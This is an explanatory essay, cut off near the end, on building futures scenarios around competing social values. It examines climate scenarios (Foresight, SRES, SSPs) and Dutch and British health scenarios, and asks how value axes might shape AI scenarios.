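# Building AI futures scenarios around divergent social values instead of technical progress

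## What scenario axes are and how values enter them

A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, not a prediction. Governments, companies and researchers usually write scenarios in sets so that planners can prepare for several futures. The European Environment Agency, in *Looking back on looking forward*, dates the formal method to the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described states of the world in which to place rival weapons systems and military strategies. The method has since spread to energy, climate, health and computing.

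Scenario axes are the ways in which the futures in a set differ, and the choice of axes determines much of what a reader can learn from the set. In many AI scenario sets, the futures differ in how fast AI systems gain abilities and who controls them. Other scenario sets vary what a society puts first, such as equity, growth or personal autonomy. The best-known examples come from climate research, in the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) of 2000 and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) that followed it. Dutch and British researchers have built health scenarios along similar lines.

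### Scenarios and forecasts

Forecasters say what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. A typical example is a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey a year earlier had given 2060.

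For each scenario, writers start from a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, such as prices or the rate of technological change, and work out what would follow. In a workshop report, the co-chairs of the working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, call scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" (IPCC, 2023).

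Forecasters and scenario writers also hold different things fixed. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, says that most forecasting models project past trends forward. A modeller can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low projections, but the relationships inside the model stay the same, so the results become less reliable the further ahead they go. Scenario writers can change those relationships. For example, they can describe a world in which people stop caring about economic growth, which a modeller can't represent just by lowering the growth rate in today's model.

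Planners can use both. Sarma and colleagues recommend handling forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners handle a possible crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

### The two-axis method

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, catalogued about two dozen techniques for making scenarios and regretted that one of them had crowded out the rest, to the point where most practitioners did not know that others existed. That one is the two-axis or "2x2" method. They credit it to Pierre Wack, who worked at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and the consultancy Global Business Network later spread it. The Government Office for Science teaches it roughly like this:

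1. List the drivers. A driver is any force that could push the subject one way or another, such as an ageing population or a fall in battery prices. Facilitators work from a checklist so that no area goes missing. The STEEPV checklist covers social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces, plus values. The rival PESTLE checklist has a heading for law and none for values.
2. Rank them by importance and by uncertainty. Planners should act now on drivers that are important and fairly certain, and can track or shelve the unimportant ones. Drivers that are both important and uncertain go forward as "critical uncertainties", ideally at least ten of them.
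3. Turn the critical uncertainties into lines and choose two. Each line runs between opposite outcomes, for example from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating productivity. A line of this kind is a scenario axis. Participants group related lines together and keep the two that matter most and do not depend on each other.
4. Cross the two lines at right angles. The four quadrants are the four ways of combining the extremes.
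5. Write four storylines. Participants fill in each quadrant (what has happened to work, shopping, politics, relations between countries?) and give it a name. The written narrative is the storyline, and modellers can later derive numbers from it.

The office's Net Zero Society project, on how British society might change by 2050, settled on economic growth and technological progress for one axis and social cohesion and institutional trust for the other. Its four futures are Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society. A value axis has competing social priorities at its extremes, such as self and community. The project's second axis is about society, but it is not a value axis because hardly anyone has low trust as a priority.

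Choosing the final pair of axes takes the most judgement. *Powering our Lives* (2008), an earlier set of scenarios about energy and buildings from the Government Office for Science, set out four tests. The axes must be independent of each other. The quadrants they form must leave room for the remaining important uncertainties. Every scenario should contain things people would welcome and things they would not, and the four scenarios together should be relevant to the decision at hand. Usually several pairs pass the first three tests.

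Some futurists distrust the format because it tends to produce one scenario that is too good to be true and another that everybody wants to avoid. A simpler limit is that two axes cover only two uncertainties. Morphological analysis, an older related method that Bishop and colleagues also describe, allows any number of uncertainties with any number of states each. But five uncertainties with three states each give 243 combinations, nearly all of which have to be discarded. Two axes keep the exercise small enough to finish, but any uncertainty outside the top two becomes background in the storylines or disappears from the scenarios altogether. This can happen to values as easily as to anything else, and a team using the PESTLE checklist may never have listed them in the first place.

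### Exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question a user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, though early practitioners such as Herman Kahn, who pioneered the method at RAND, would have refused to call these scenarios. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a target.

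The two-axis method produces exploratory scenarios. Normative scenarios usually come from backcasting, which starts from a fixed end point and works backwards to the present. Bishop and colleagues give an example from NASA, where John Anderson asked engineers to suppose that a one-day trip to Jupiter had already happened, although the fastest existing rockets would have needed months. The engineers named the technologies the trip required, then the technologies those required, and so on until they reached something they could start work on. Backcasting from a social target works the same way, except that people first have to agree on the target.

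A scenario set can include a value axis without being normative, although the word "normative" seems to cover any scenario with values in it. Such a set can be purely exploratory, showing that a society might put equity or growth first without recommending either. One study can also hold both types. In the Net Zero Society project, which the Government Office for Science summarises in *Net zero societies*, the team described four quite different societies, then modelled how each could reach the same net-zero emissions target and at what cost.

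Exploratory scenarios are not necessarily neutral, though. The Government Office for Science tells its users that scenarios are neither good nor bad. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI, quotes the foresight researcher Cynthia Selin, who calls scenarios "always selective and political". Both can be right, because scenario writers may decline to endorse any of their four futures and still steer readers' discussion by choosing the two uncertainties it centres on.

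### Three roles for values

Values can enter a scenario set as a driver, as a goal or as a yardstick.

As a driver, values are what people inside the scenario want. Voters who put security first will fund different things from voters who put fairness first, and this changes what happens. If scenario writers think this matters a lot but don't know which values will prevail, they can make values an axis. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) finds something close to this in much scenario work, where qualitative scenarios typically reflect a preference for global or national governance and a choice between exploiting the environment and sustaining it.

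When values serve as a scenario's goal, its writers or whoever commissioned them choose a future they consider worth having and backcast from it, meaning they work backward to the steps that could lead there. The people in the storyline don't need to share this goal, although it will be hard to reach if none of them do.

Values serve as a yardstick when they determine which outcomes count as good. Users of scenarios need this yardstick even when the set has no value axis and no goal. Sarma and colleagues separate this role from forecasting. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

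*Powering our Lives* shows that scenarios can include values without using them as an axis. Its energy scenarios started from seven groups of drivers, including public attitudes, but the two axes are the openness of states towards one another and the type of innovation that attracts investment. Values appear in the storylines instead.

| Scenario | Relations between states | Innovation | Values in the storyline |
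|---|---|---|---|
| Resourceful Regions | Bounded, bilateral deals | Improve existing systems | Self-reliance, heritage, security |
| Sunshine State | Bounded, bilateral deals | Build new systems | Self-direction, willingness to try new ideas |
| Green Growth | Open, multilateral | Build new systems | Universalism, benevolence |
| Carbon Creativity | Open, multilateral | Improve existing systems | Continuity, security, universalism |

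In Sunshine State, an energy shock changes people's values. Oil production peaks earlier than expected, power cuts and fuel shortages follow, and people come to favour self-direction and local institutions. Because of these new values, towns take their utilities back into local management, and neighbours share cars and trade hours of their time instead of money. Values are therefore an indirect driver in this set of scenarios. They are not a goal, since the authors wanted good and bad in every quadrant and presented none as the future to aim for.

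People in Sunshine State no longer judge their society by economic growth, and their government publishes a "sunshine index" of domestic progress. The Government Office for Science also ran workshops in which participants scored sample policies in all four scenarios, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The aim was to find robust policies, which do acceptably well in every scenario of a set. The scoring rules included no instruction to switch to a different index for Sunshine State. A policy that slowed growth and strengthened neighbourhoods could therefore have lost marks there, even though Sunshine State was the only scenario whose inhabitants would have welcomed it.

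A more relevant gap here is that the set gives each quadrant only one outlook. No two scenarios share the same politics and kind of innovation but differ in values, so a reader cannot tell how much the values contributed to any of the four outcomes.

### The question for AI scenarios

A capability-led AI scenario branches mainly on what AI systems can do and when. For example, in one future AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks without help by a certain date, and in another they cannot. Sarma and colleagues propose this threshold as a signal for planners to revise their assumptions. Values are usually not part of such a scenario, and readers judge it by their own.

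An alignment target is the values, instructions or procedure that an AI system's makers want it to follow. "Do what the user asks" is one possible target, and "do what a fair vote of everyone affected would choose" is another. Theories of alignment targets are relevant here because societies with different priorities might want different targets.

On the capability-first view, the futures in a set of AI scenarios should differ in what AI can do, because a planner can learn little from a society's priorities without knowing AI's capabilities. On the values-first view, they should differ in their value pathways, which are courses of social development that follow from what a society puts first, and AI should develop differently along each. The crossed view uses one axis for capability and another for values. For example, a society that prizes equity would appear once with modest AI and once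 with very powerful AI, and so would a society that prizes growth.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. A value axis makes half the scenarios in the matrix redundant if advanced AI produces much the same outcome whatever people want, but a capability axis alone hides important differences if societies with the same AI systems can have very different outcomes. The rest is about whether a society's values should change the alignment targets that developers choose and what governments do. Scenarios cannot settle the factual part, because their writers assume the answer. But writers who cross the two axes must state, for each quadrant, what the values change and what the technology changes. They also have the most to write, since two priorities at three levels of capability already make six storylines, and each needs a believable account of how that society would use machines it does not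 yet have.

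## Climate scenarios built on competing social priorities

Climate researchers need descriptions of society decades further into the future than most planners look. The damage a flood does in 2080 will depend on who lives by the river and what they could afford to build there, and emissions until then will depend on population and how people live. Around 2000, several teams wrote scenarios to meet this need. Two of the best-known sets, one British and one from the IPCC, used social priorities as one of their two axes.

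### Four British worlds

*Environmental Futures* (Berkhout, Skea and Eames, 1999) contains four scenarios written for Foresight, a British government programme in which expert panels considered the long-term future of fields such as energy and transport. The scenarios differ along a values axis, from consumerism to community, and a governance axis, from interdependence, where international institutions hold much of the power, to autonomy, where nations and regions keep it.

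| World | Values | Governance | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | Consumerism | Interdependence | Private consumption, integrated world trade, light regulation |
| Provincial Enterprise | Consumerism | Autonomy | Private consumption, short-term aims, national and regional interests first |
| Global Sustainability | Community | Interdependence | Collective action on the environment through global institutions |
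| Local Stewardship | Community | Autonomy | Small-scale regional economies, markets under social regulation |

*E-topia?* (Eames, Berkhout and colleagues, 2000) explains the choice of axes. An earlier review of futures studies had found five main dimensions of change: population and settlement, economic growth, technology, governance, and social and political values. The team started from governance and values because they thought these largely determine growth and technology. Regulators and consumers decide which inventions spread, as the team illustrated with genetically modified food.

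The Energy Futures Task Force's *Fuelling the Future* (2000) shows how values could shape an energy system. In its World Markets scenario, people give global environmental problems a low priority, so renewable energy gets little help. Investors want high returns, which rules out projects that cost a lot to build and pay back slowly, including nuclear power. Gas therefore dominates, and companies build small, modular plants. More people live alone, and high incomes let them run bigger homes with air conditioning, so demand for electricity keeps growing. The task force considered this a realistic path from the Britain of 2000 but doubted it could last, because fossil fuels would eventually become scarce or expensive and environmental pressure would build up.

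It is hard to say how much of that chain is due to values. Eames and colleagues combined the desire for personal freedom with competitive markets and a small state at the individualist end of their axis. These often go together, but a country could have one without the others, and a reader who sees no new nuclear plants in World Markets can't tell whether people's wishes or market rules are responsible. The team also treated values and governance as independent, though they admitted that a democracy needs democratic values to work. They acknowledged that writing a storyline is "primarily an act of the imagination".

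The team also applied the same two axes to the internet. In CyberSpace, the individualist and global world, networks converge and people rely on mobile devices. In DigitalIslands, which is individualist but national, networks are less compatible and people rely more on fixed devices such as interactive television. A digital divide persisted in all four worlds, although the problem shifted from getting connected to getting access to services. Cheaper goods also encouraged people to consume more in every world. The differences between the worlds follow from the team's starting assumption that social and political settings shape technology.

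The values axis resembles a theory in anthropology. Cultural theorists, following the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, trace disputes over risk to a few basic outlooks. According to *World Views*, a university teaching table, individualists value growth and consider nature robust, egalitarians value equity and consider nature fragile, and hierarchists value stability and consider nature tolerant within limits. *The development and use of the UK environmental futures scenarios* (Eames and Skea, 2003) examines the British scenarios from this perspective. *Consumption and the Environment in Europe* uses cultural theory as one source for storylines such as "Individualist Europe".

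World Markets suits individualists and Local Stewardship suits egalitarians. Global Sustainability, with its international agencies and regulated markets, probably suits hierarchists, and Provincial Enterprise has no obvious match. If the cultural theorists are right, values and factual beliefs go together. People in World Markets may neglect the atmosphere partly because they think it is resilient, and better evidence might then change their behaviour without changing what they want. A scenario writer who puts "values" on an axis may therefore be varying factual beliefs as well.

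### How British planners used them

The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which helped British organisations prepare for climate change, needed social scenarios to use alongside its climate projections. A team led from the University of Sussex developed a national set for it, with links to both Foresight and SRES, and UKCIP's *Socio-economic scenarios for climate change impact assessment* (2001) is a guide to that set. In *Socio-economic futures in climate change impact assessment*, Berkhout, Hertin and Jordan (2002) argued that researchers had not done enough to connect the study of climate impacts with that of social change. They valued scenarios mainly as a way for participants to learn together.

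A Foresight study of flooding combined climate projections with the four worlds, as Burdett, Cooksey and colleagues (2006) describe in *Environment Agency scenarios 2030*. The team found that if flood policy and spending stayed the same, economic risk could rise up to twentyfold by the 2080s, because the climate would worsen while the value of buildings and infrastructure grew. The team then tested possible responses in each world. The responses failed more measures of sustainability in the two consumerist worlds, and none scored highly in all four. Storing water across whole river catchments, planning land use and realigning coastal defences came closest to being robust.

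Civil servants had more trouble with the scenarios when they wanted numbers. In 2001 analysts from three parts of the British government used the four worlds to study how the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% from 1997 levels by about 2050. Turnpenny (2002), in *Reviewing organisational use of scenarios*, spent that summer in one of the departments and reviewed the group's work. The analysts' figures for 2050 differed a good deal between worlds in some sectors and little in others:

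- Homes used about twice as much energy in World Markets as in Local Stewardship.
- Transport emissions in Provincial Enterprise were about three times those in either community-minded world.
- Industrial emissions in Local Stewardship were only 12% below those in World Markets. Faster growth in World Markets raised output but also paid for more efficient equipment, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

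The analysts assumed much of this themselves, for example that people in Local Stewardship keep their homes cooler. The figures therefore show what follows if values change behaviour by that much. The industrial result is more interesting than the other two because it shows that a large difference in priorities can make little difference to the outcome when its effects offset each other.

Turnpenny's main complaint was that the group had gone straight from the names of the worlds to figures, without discussing what life in them would be like. The Local Stewardship world could have fuel-cell cars, or it could equally have so little trade that people have to grow more of their own food and nobody develops such cars. Each department had made its own guess, and their figures disagreed. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, working with four very similar worlds, had described each one in detail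 for the Netherlands before using numbers to gauge the scale of things.

### From storyline to numbers in SRES

The IPCC commissioned SRES to replace emissions scenarios it had written in 1990 and 1992. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015), in *The roads ahead*, describe its axes as economic versus environmental orientation and global versus regional orientation, which makes it a near relation of the British set. Nakićenović, Davidson and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers, Special Report on Emission Scenarios*, set out the four storylines:

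- **A1** is a world of very rapid economic growth and efficient new technology, in which poor regions catch up with rich ones.
- **A2** is a divided world that emphasises self-reliance and local identity. Growth per person is slower than in the other storylines.
- **B1** emphasises global solutions to economic, social and environmental problems, including greater equity. The economy shifts towards services and information and uses less material.
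- **B2** shares B1's concern for the environment and equity but looks for local solutions.

To derive emissions from each storyline, the teams first chose a published population projection that suited it. They gave A1 and B1 a low projection, in which world population reaches 8.7 billion in 2050 and then falls towards 7 billion by 2100. They gave B2 a medium projection of 10.4 billion for 2100, and A2 a high one of 15 billion.

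In every scenario, total world output in 2100 is between 10 and 26 times as large as in 2000. The income gap between regions gradually closes in A1 and B1.

Six teams then fed these assumptions into integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, energy and land use to emissions. They produced 40 scenarios. For 26 of them the teams agreed on common figures for population and economic growth, so that differences within a storyline came mainly from the models. For the other 14, modellers put their own numbers on the storylines. (A1 alone was also split into three groups by energy technology.)

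The difference in values between scenarios is easy to miss in the numbers. A1 and B1 have the same population curve, although people in A1 pursue growth and people in B1 pursue sustainability. The difference enters later, through assumptions about the structure of the economy and how much material it uses. The IPCC had told the writers to leave out any new climate policy, so people in B1 put the environment first everywhere and yet take no new action on the climate. Such a society is strange to imagine, but it helps modellers estimate how far other priorities alone would reduce emissions.

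### How the SSPs moved values off the axes

The SSPs instead start from what makes the climate problem hard. They vary along two axes, challenges to mitigation (cutting emissions) and challenges to adaptation (coping with the warming that happens anyway). In a society with high challenges to mitigation, any given emissions target is hard to meet, perhaps because energy demand is high or countries refuse to cooperate. The pathways leave out climate change and climate policy, which researchers add afterwards.

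O'Neill and colleagues describe how experts listed the features of society likely to make mitigation or adaptation harder, in six groups, from demographics and lifestyle to institutions and technology. The experts combined these features into narratives, checked whether each narrative would produce the intended challenges, and revised it until it did. The approach resembles backcasting, except that the end points did not have to be desirable. The designers wrote a narrative for each of the four combinations of high and low challenges to mitigation and adaptation. They added a middle pathway, SSP2, because users of earlier sets had tended to pick one scenario as the central case.

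This method lets designers choose a feature of a scenario for its consequences. Demographers have no agreed theory of how fertility will change in countries where it is already low. The designers therefore assumed low fertility and low migration for rich countries in SSP3, a world of rival regions, partly because a very old population would have more trouble coping with some climate impacts. They assumed high fertility for rich countries in SSP5 so that at least one pathway would have substantial population growth there.

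Values moved into the narratives, where they do different amounts of work:

| | SSP1, Sustainability | SSP4, Inequality | SSP5, Fossil-fueled Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy favours | Sustainable development | The political and business elite | Free markets, development, education and health |
| Growth per person | High in poorer countries, medium in rich ones | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | High |
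| Inequality | Falls within and between countries | High, especially within countries | Falls strongly, especially between countries |
| Technology | Rapid, directed away from fossil fuels | Rapid in high-tech sectors, slow elsewhere | Rapid, directed towards fossil fuels |
| Challenges to mitigation | Low | Low | High |
| Challenges to adaptation | Low | High | Low |

Values matter most in SSP1, where people in rich countries begin to care more about well-being than about growth as evidence mounts of the harm done by pollution and inequality. They accept somewhat slower growth, eat less meat, buy fewer material goods and help poorer countries to develop. In SSP5, people trust competitive markets and innovation. They invest heavily in schools and health care, burn abundant fossil fuels, and expect to manage the environment through technology, including geoengineering if necessary.

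Of the pathways in the set, SSP1 and SSP5 come closest to testing the effect of values. Both have good education, rapid technological progress, low world population growth and falling inequality, but they differ greatly in how hard it is to cut emissions. The test is imperfect because the designers also varied trade and migration. O'Neill and colleagues judge that overall welfare is higher in SSP1 once equity and the environment count alongside income. That standard is much closer to the priorities of people in SSP1. Someone in SSP5 who cared mainly about income might rank SSP5 higher.

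SSP4 depends much less on people's ideals. Access to education is unequal, technology replaces low-skilled jobs, and the income gap between owners of capital and everyone else widens. A small elite gains political power and uses it to protect its position. Cutting emissions is fairly easy in this world, because growth is modest and the elite has low-carbon technology and can act quickly. Most other people have little income and no effective institutions to help them adapt to climate change.

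SSP4 is probably the best argument for the new method. O'Neill and colleagues found it less well represented in earlier sets, and a team that started from self versus community might easily have missed it. The designers needed a world where mitigation was easy and adaptation hard, and had to work out what sort of society that would be. They also ended up with two quite different societies, SSP1 and SSP4, in which emissions are relatively easy to cut, whereas a reader of the SRES storylines might have concluded that easy cuts required green values.

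With this design, users can no longer tell the effect of a priority from how the scenarios are arranged. To learn what happens when a society chooses equity over growth, they have to separate the effect of that choice from the effects of everything else the designers changed to reach the right corner. Each corner could also hold several different societies, but the set includes only one. O'Neill and colleagues note that a version of SSP1 with a far larger shift towards low consumption would fit in the same corner, with much lower growth and energy demand.

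Many users of the SSPs never encounter the values behind them. *Monitoring Sustainable Global Development Along Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2023) cites a 2020 count of more than 1,370 studies that had used the SSPs, and more have followed. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes emissions, population and national income from all five pathways and extends them to 2300. That is a reasonable use of the data, but in such a calculation the loss of interest in growth that defines SSP1 appears only as a slightly lower income curve, much as Local Stewardship had been reduced in Whitehall to a lower living-room temperature.

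### The same few futures

Scenario teams keep arriving at similar worlds, often called archetypes. Burdett and colleagues reviewed eight scenario systems, including the British worlds, SRES, Shell's 2005 scenarios and the United Nations' Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. They found that nearly all covered how far globalisation goes, how nations and localities react to it, and whether societies move away from intensive industry. One of the eight, by the Global Scenario Group, sorts futures into three broad classes: Conventional Worlds, where society continues much as it is; Barbarization, where it collapses or armed forces hold it together; and Great Transitions, where new values lead to a sustainable society.

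Burdett and colleagues tried to move away from the British framework, which they said had become "a de facto standard" in government. They saw no reason why international bodies should take a longer view than national ones, and cited the G8 and the International Monetary Fund as counterexamples. So they dropped the governance axis and used two others, one running from growth-led to sustainability-led government and the other from material to dematerialised consumption. One resulting scenario, Restoration, still looked a lot like Global Sustainability and B1. Even their boldest scenario, Survivor, in which Britain is recovering from economic collapse, closely resembled one the same consultancy had written for a Foresight project on transport.

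O'Neill and colleagues write that the recurring themes may show what matters for climate research, but may also reflect "a certain lock-in" to one way of framing environmental scenarios. Burdett and colleagues likewise found the agreement between very different expert organisations only partly reassuring.

Agreement between these scenario sets is weak evidence that they cover the important futures, because the teams built on each other's work. The UKCIP scenarios were linked to both Foresight and SRES, and the SSP designers drew on SRES and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 share features with B1, A2 and the fossil-fuel version of A1. More recently, *Creating the UK socio-economic scenarios for climate resilience*, by Harrison, Pedde and Harmáčková, describes five new British scenarios that follow the SSP framework and were developed with stakeholders from several sectors.

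A better defence of archetypes is that they are convenient. The Whitehall analysts chose the Foresight worlds partly because they could compare them with many other sets. More than a thousand studies that share the same five pathways are also far easier to combine than studies that each use a different future. Burdett and colleagues would keep the shared sets but reconsider any scenario work within five years. This seems sensible, but it won't help much if each new team starts by reading the old scenarios.

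### Missing societies

A more serious criticism is that scenario writers leave out societies they find hard to imagine or would not choose. Post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop treating growth as a goal, have the clearest case. In every SRES scenario, world output grows at least tenfold by 2100. People in SSP1 care less about growth, but rich countries still grow at a medium rate.

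O'Neill and colleagues concede much of this. They plotted their pathways by growth, environmental sustainability and what they call societal sustainability, meaning equity and governance, and found two gaps: a low-growth world that does well socially and environmentally, and a world with medium to high growth that does badly on both. In the published set, the two fastest-growing pathways, SSP1 and SSP5, also have high equity and social cohesion, while the slow-growing ones, SSP3 and SSP4, are divided and unequal. A policymaker who looks only at the five pathways could easily conclude that a fair society requires growth, although the designers never tried the missing worlds that would break this link.

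This need not mean that the designers favoured growth. They wanted scenarios that covered a range of climate challenges, and another version of SSP1 would have duplicated a part of that range. They also wrote that their canon "is not exclusive" and invited others to add alternative storylines, which modellers have begun to do. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025) cites a systematic review that found 75 modelling studies related to degrowth or post-growth, and reports that users of integrated assessment models have proposed Sustainable Development Pathways to answer some of the criticism of the SSPs. It also notes that integrated assessment models were not originally meant for post-growth scenarios, and that no general framework yet sets out what a model would need in order to represent them. Adding storylines will therefore not close the whole gap, because part of it comes from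 the modelling tools.

The critics still have a point about defaults, because an alternative pathway that a few dozen teams explore has less influence than the five that everybody uses.

The equity objection is about who gets to be rich in these futures and who decides. Eleven of the twelve people who wrote the SSP narratives gave addresses in Europe or the United States, and the twelfth worked in Bangkok for the Stockholm Environment Institute. An address is poor evidence of a person's values, and the writers did consult more widely, collecting 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers. The axes are a bigger concern, because a fair society and a deeply unfair one can get the same rating for mitigation. SSP4 counts as a world with low challenges to mitigation because an elite can act decisively, even though vulnerable groups have little say in its institutions.

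In the designers' defence, SSP4's poor rating for adaptation reflects much of the harm that inequality does. And because the pathways leave out climate policy, the modellers who add policies later must decide which countries should cut emissions first and who should pay. That division of labour is reasonable, but those modellers usually take the income figures as given. If a pathway keeps a region poor until 2100, a study built on it will start from that poverty, however fairly it shares out the emissions cuts.

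## Health scenarios built on equity, autonomy and cost

People with different priorities often disagree about what counts as being healthy, so health planners lack an agreed measure like the tonne of carbon dioxide that climate researchers use. Two government-backed teams built scenarios around such disagreements. In 2007, a British team writing about obesity used two axes, one of which represented values. In 2014, Dutch researchers used no axes and wrote an ideal future for each of four competing goals.

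### Four Dutch ideals

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) has reported on the nation's future health about every four years since 1993, and the health ministry draws the themes of its policy memorandum from these reports. *The Public Health Status and Foresight report 2014* (Schoemaker, Van Loon et al., 2019) explains why the sixth edition needed a new method. Local health services had begun to write their own versions, which concentrated on alcohol, overweight and depression. Local policymakers also cared about neighbourhood cohesion, informal care and whether disabled people could take part in society, but found little about these in the reports.

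The team borrowed its solution from a 2010 study of Dutch nature policy. Researchers in that study had asked people why they cared about nature and turned the answers, which ranged from its intrinsic value to its usefulness, into four desirable futures.

For health, the team started with a trend scenario, which extends past trends on the assumption that the government adopts no new policies. RIVM's *A healthier Netherlands with more people living with a chronic disease* (2014) projects that in 2030 life expectancy would reach 82 for men and 85 for women, and about 40% of the population would have a chronic disease, up from 32%. The gap in life expectancy between people with low and high education levels would stay at six years or widen slightly. The team was least sure about health spending, because nobody yet knew what recent reforms would do to it.

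More than 100 people from patient organisations, unions, insurers, the health professions and government then took part in three meetings. At the first, in December 2012, the researchers presented the provisional trends and asked participants what they expected and wanted from public health. They condensed the answers into four challenges and built a "perspective" around each one that ranked it above the other three. At the second meeting, in April 2013, participants said whether they recognised the draft perspectives, and they added detail. At the third, in June, they discussed where the perspectives would help or hinder one another.

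Each perspective includes a picture of the Netherlands in 2040 and a strategy for getting there, so the four are normative scenarios:

| | In the Best of Health | Everyone Participates | Taking Personal Control | Healthy Prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge put first | Keep people healthy as long as possible and cure illness promptly | Support vulnerable people and enable them to take part in society | Promote autonomy and freedom of choice | Keep care affordable |
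| You are healthy if | You have no disease | You participate | Your quality of life is good by your own standards | You generate no costs for treatment or long-term care |
| Good care | Cures the ill and prevents early death | Enables people to participate, especially the vulnerable | Ensures well-being as each person defines it | Is relevant and cost-effective, as the ministry and insurers define it |
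| Indicators | Life expectancy, chronic illness, burden of disease | Jobs for chronically ill people, participation of disabled people, social gaps in perceived health | Self-control, self-reported health, shared decision-making | Health costs per person, household consumption, output per hour worked |

A woman with diabetes who works full time and feels fine would be unhealthy in the first perspective, healthy in the second and third, and a cost in the fourth. People who hold these views could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether the health system had served her well.

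Schoemaker and colleagues give the example of Dutch nursing homes, where strict guidelines on food and infection may stop a family from bringing a resident his favourite food on his birthday. The rules make sense if good care means preventing disease, but if residents define good care for themselves, refusing the food makes his care worse.

The team also concluded that earlier editions of the report had mostly followed In the Best of Health, with some influence from Everyone Participates, although nobody had presented them as the view of one camp. Even a seemingly neutral forecast of disease rates involves a prior choice to measure disease.

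### What the public chose

In November and December 2013 a polling agency tested the perspectives on the Dutch public. It invited 1,176 members of an online panel, of whom 876 responded, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents found the four perspectives recognisable and distinct enough. When they had to pick one, 38% chose Everyone Participates, 27% In the Best of Health, 21% Healthy Prosperity and 14% Taking Personal Control.

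No perspective came near a majority, which supports the team's decision not to recommend one. Personal control scored surprisingly low, given that many policy papers of the time called for a stronger role for citizens and patients. Still, a forced choice shows only which goal people would put first. Someone who picked participation may have wanted autonomy nearly as much, and most people presumably wanted some of all four.

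Respondents also made their choice before the team asked experts about side effects. A person who chose Everyone Participates in December 2013 did not know that the experts would expect it to raise health spending. The survey therefore measured the appeal of four ideals, and support might have shifted if respondents had been told how pursuing each ideal would affect the other three.

### What the experts expected

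The team held four expert meetings in February and March 2014 to compile that list. Each meeting covered the indicators of one perspective: life expectancy and disease, participation, autonomy, or budgets and the economy. The experts at every meeting still considered all four perspectives.

The experts met in an electronic meeting room where they could enter scores and comments on a shared system. They rated how each perspective and its strategy would change three indicators by 2040 compared with the trend scenario, from −2 (substantially worse) to +2 (substantially better). They could then explain their ratings anonymously, discuss the explanations on the screen and enter final scores. Four perspectives and three indicators gave 12 average scores per meeting, or 48 across the four meetings.

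Each perspective improved its own indicators, as it should, since the team had written the strategy for that purpose. The effects on the other perspectives' indicators are more informative. Several were positive:

- Better health leaves people with long-term illnesses less restricted, which helps them take part in society.
- Education and jobs for vulnerable groups could reduce the burden of disease across the whole population.
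- Improvements in health, education and productivity together make the country richer in the long run.

Other effects bring the goals into conflict. More freedom of choice would make it harder for some vulnerable people to participate, because they are poorly equipped to cope with the choices. A government that pushed for longer lives could pressure people to live healthily, which would reduce their autonomy. It would also reduce autonomy if it restricted people's choice of care to save money. Better health and more participation might cost more, which would conflict with the goal of affordable care even if they made the country richer.

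The experts expected more choice for everyone to hurt the participation of vulnerable people, but they expected support for participation to increase those people's autonomy. The Dutch team could find a policy that served both autonomy and participation because it treated them as separate goals. If they had been opposite ends of an axis from self to community, a gain in one would have required a loss in the other.

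The ratings are still opinions about the future. A score of +1 does not translate into years of life or euros, and an average of zero could mean that everyone expected no effect or that half the raters expected a large gain and the other half a large loss. Readers also can't simply add the scores up. If a perspective gets +1 for life expectancy and −1 for health costs, the two cancel out only for a reader who cares equally about both, and the four camps disagree about how much each matters.

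The experts also rated each value together with one particular strategy, so their ratings can't separate a conflict between two values from a conflict between two sets of policies. For example, a government that prized autonomy could pay advisers to help people who struggle with complicated choices, which might reduce the conflict with participation. Because the experts considered the perspectives one at a time, their scores are of little use for judging a coalition government that pursues two or three goals at once, the kind the Netherlands usually has. Schoemaker and colleagues accept that none of the four futures would come about in isolation.

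### Obesity in four British worlds

The British obesity scenarios belong to the same Foresight programme as the four environmental worlds of 1999. Chipperfield, O’Brien and colleagues developed them over six months in 2006, looking ahead to 2050 (*Tackling Obesities*). At a two-day workshop, people from universities, government and business listed issues that might affect obesity and grouped them into 29 drivers, including the farming system, the future of the home, trust in leaders and attitudes to obesity.

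Participants picked out five drivers as especially significant. Only one, growing individualism combined with falling trust in people in positions of responsibility, was mainly about values. The others covered the environment, buildings and transport, business models, and farming and the food industry. After considering normative scenarios and other designs, the project team tried eight possible structures and chose a two-axis matrix because it best accommodated all the key drivers. The team judged both axes, values and the nature of society's response, to be particularly important uncertainties for obesity. Putting values on an axis also let the team explore how far people hold individuals or society responsible for the problem.

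The values axis runs from priority for oneself to priority for the community and wider society. The other axis describes how a society responds to long-term problems such as climate change, ageing and obesity, from anticipating and preparing for them to reacting and trying to limit the damage. This second axis may also be partly about values. The workshop's list of drivers included long-term versus short-term mindsets under "Values and behaviour", and a society that plans for 2050 presumably cares more about the people who will live then.

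The team wrote a storyline for each combination:

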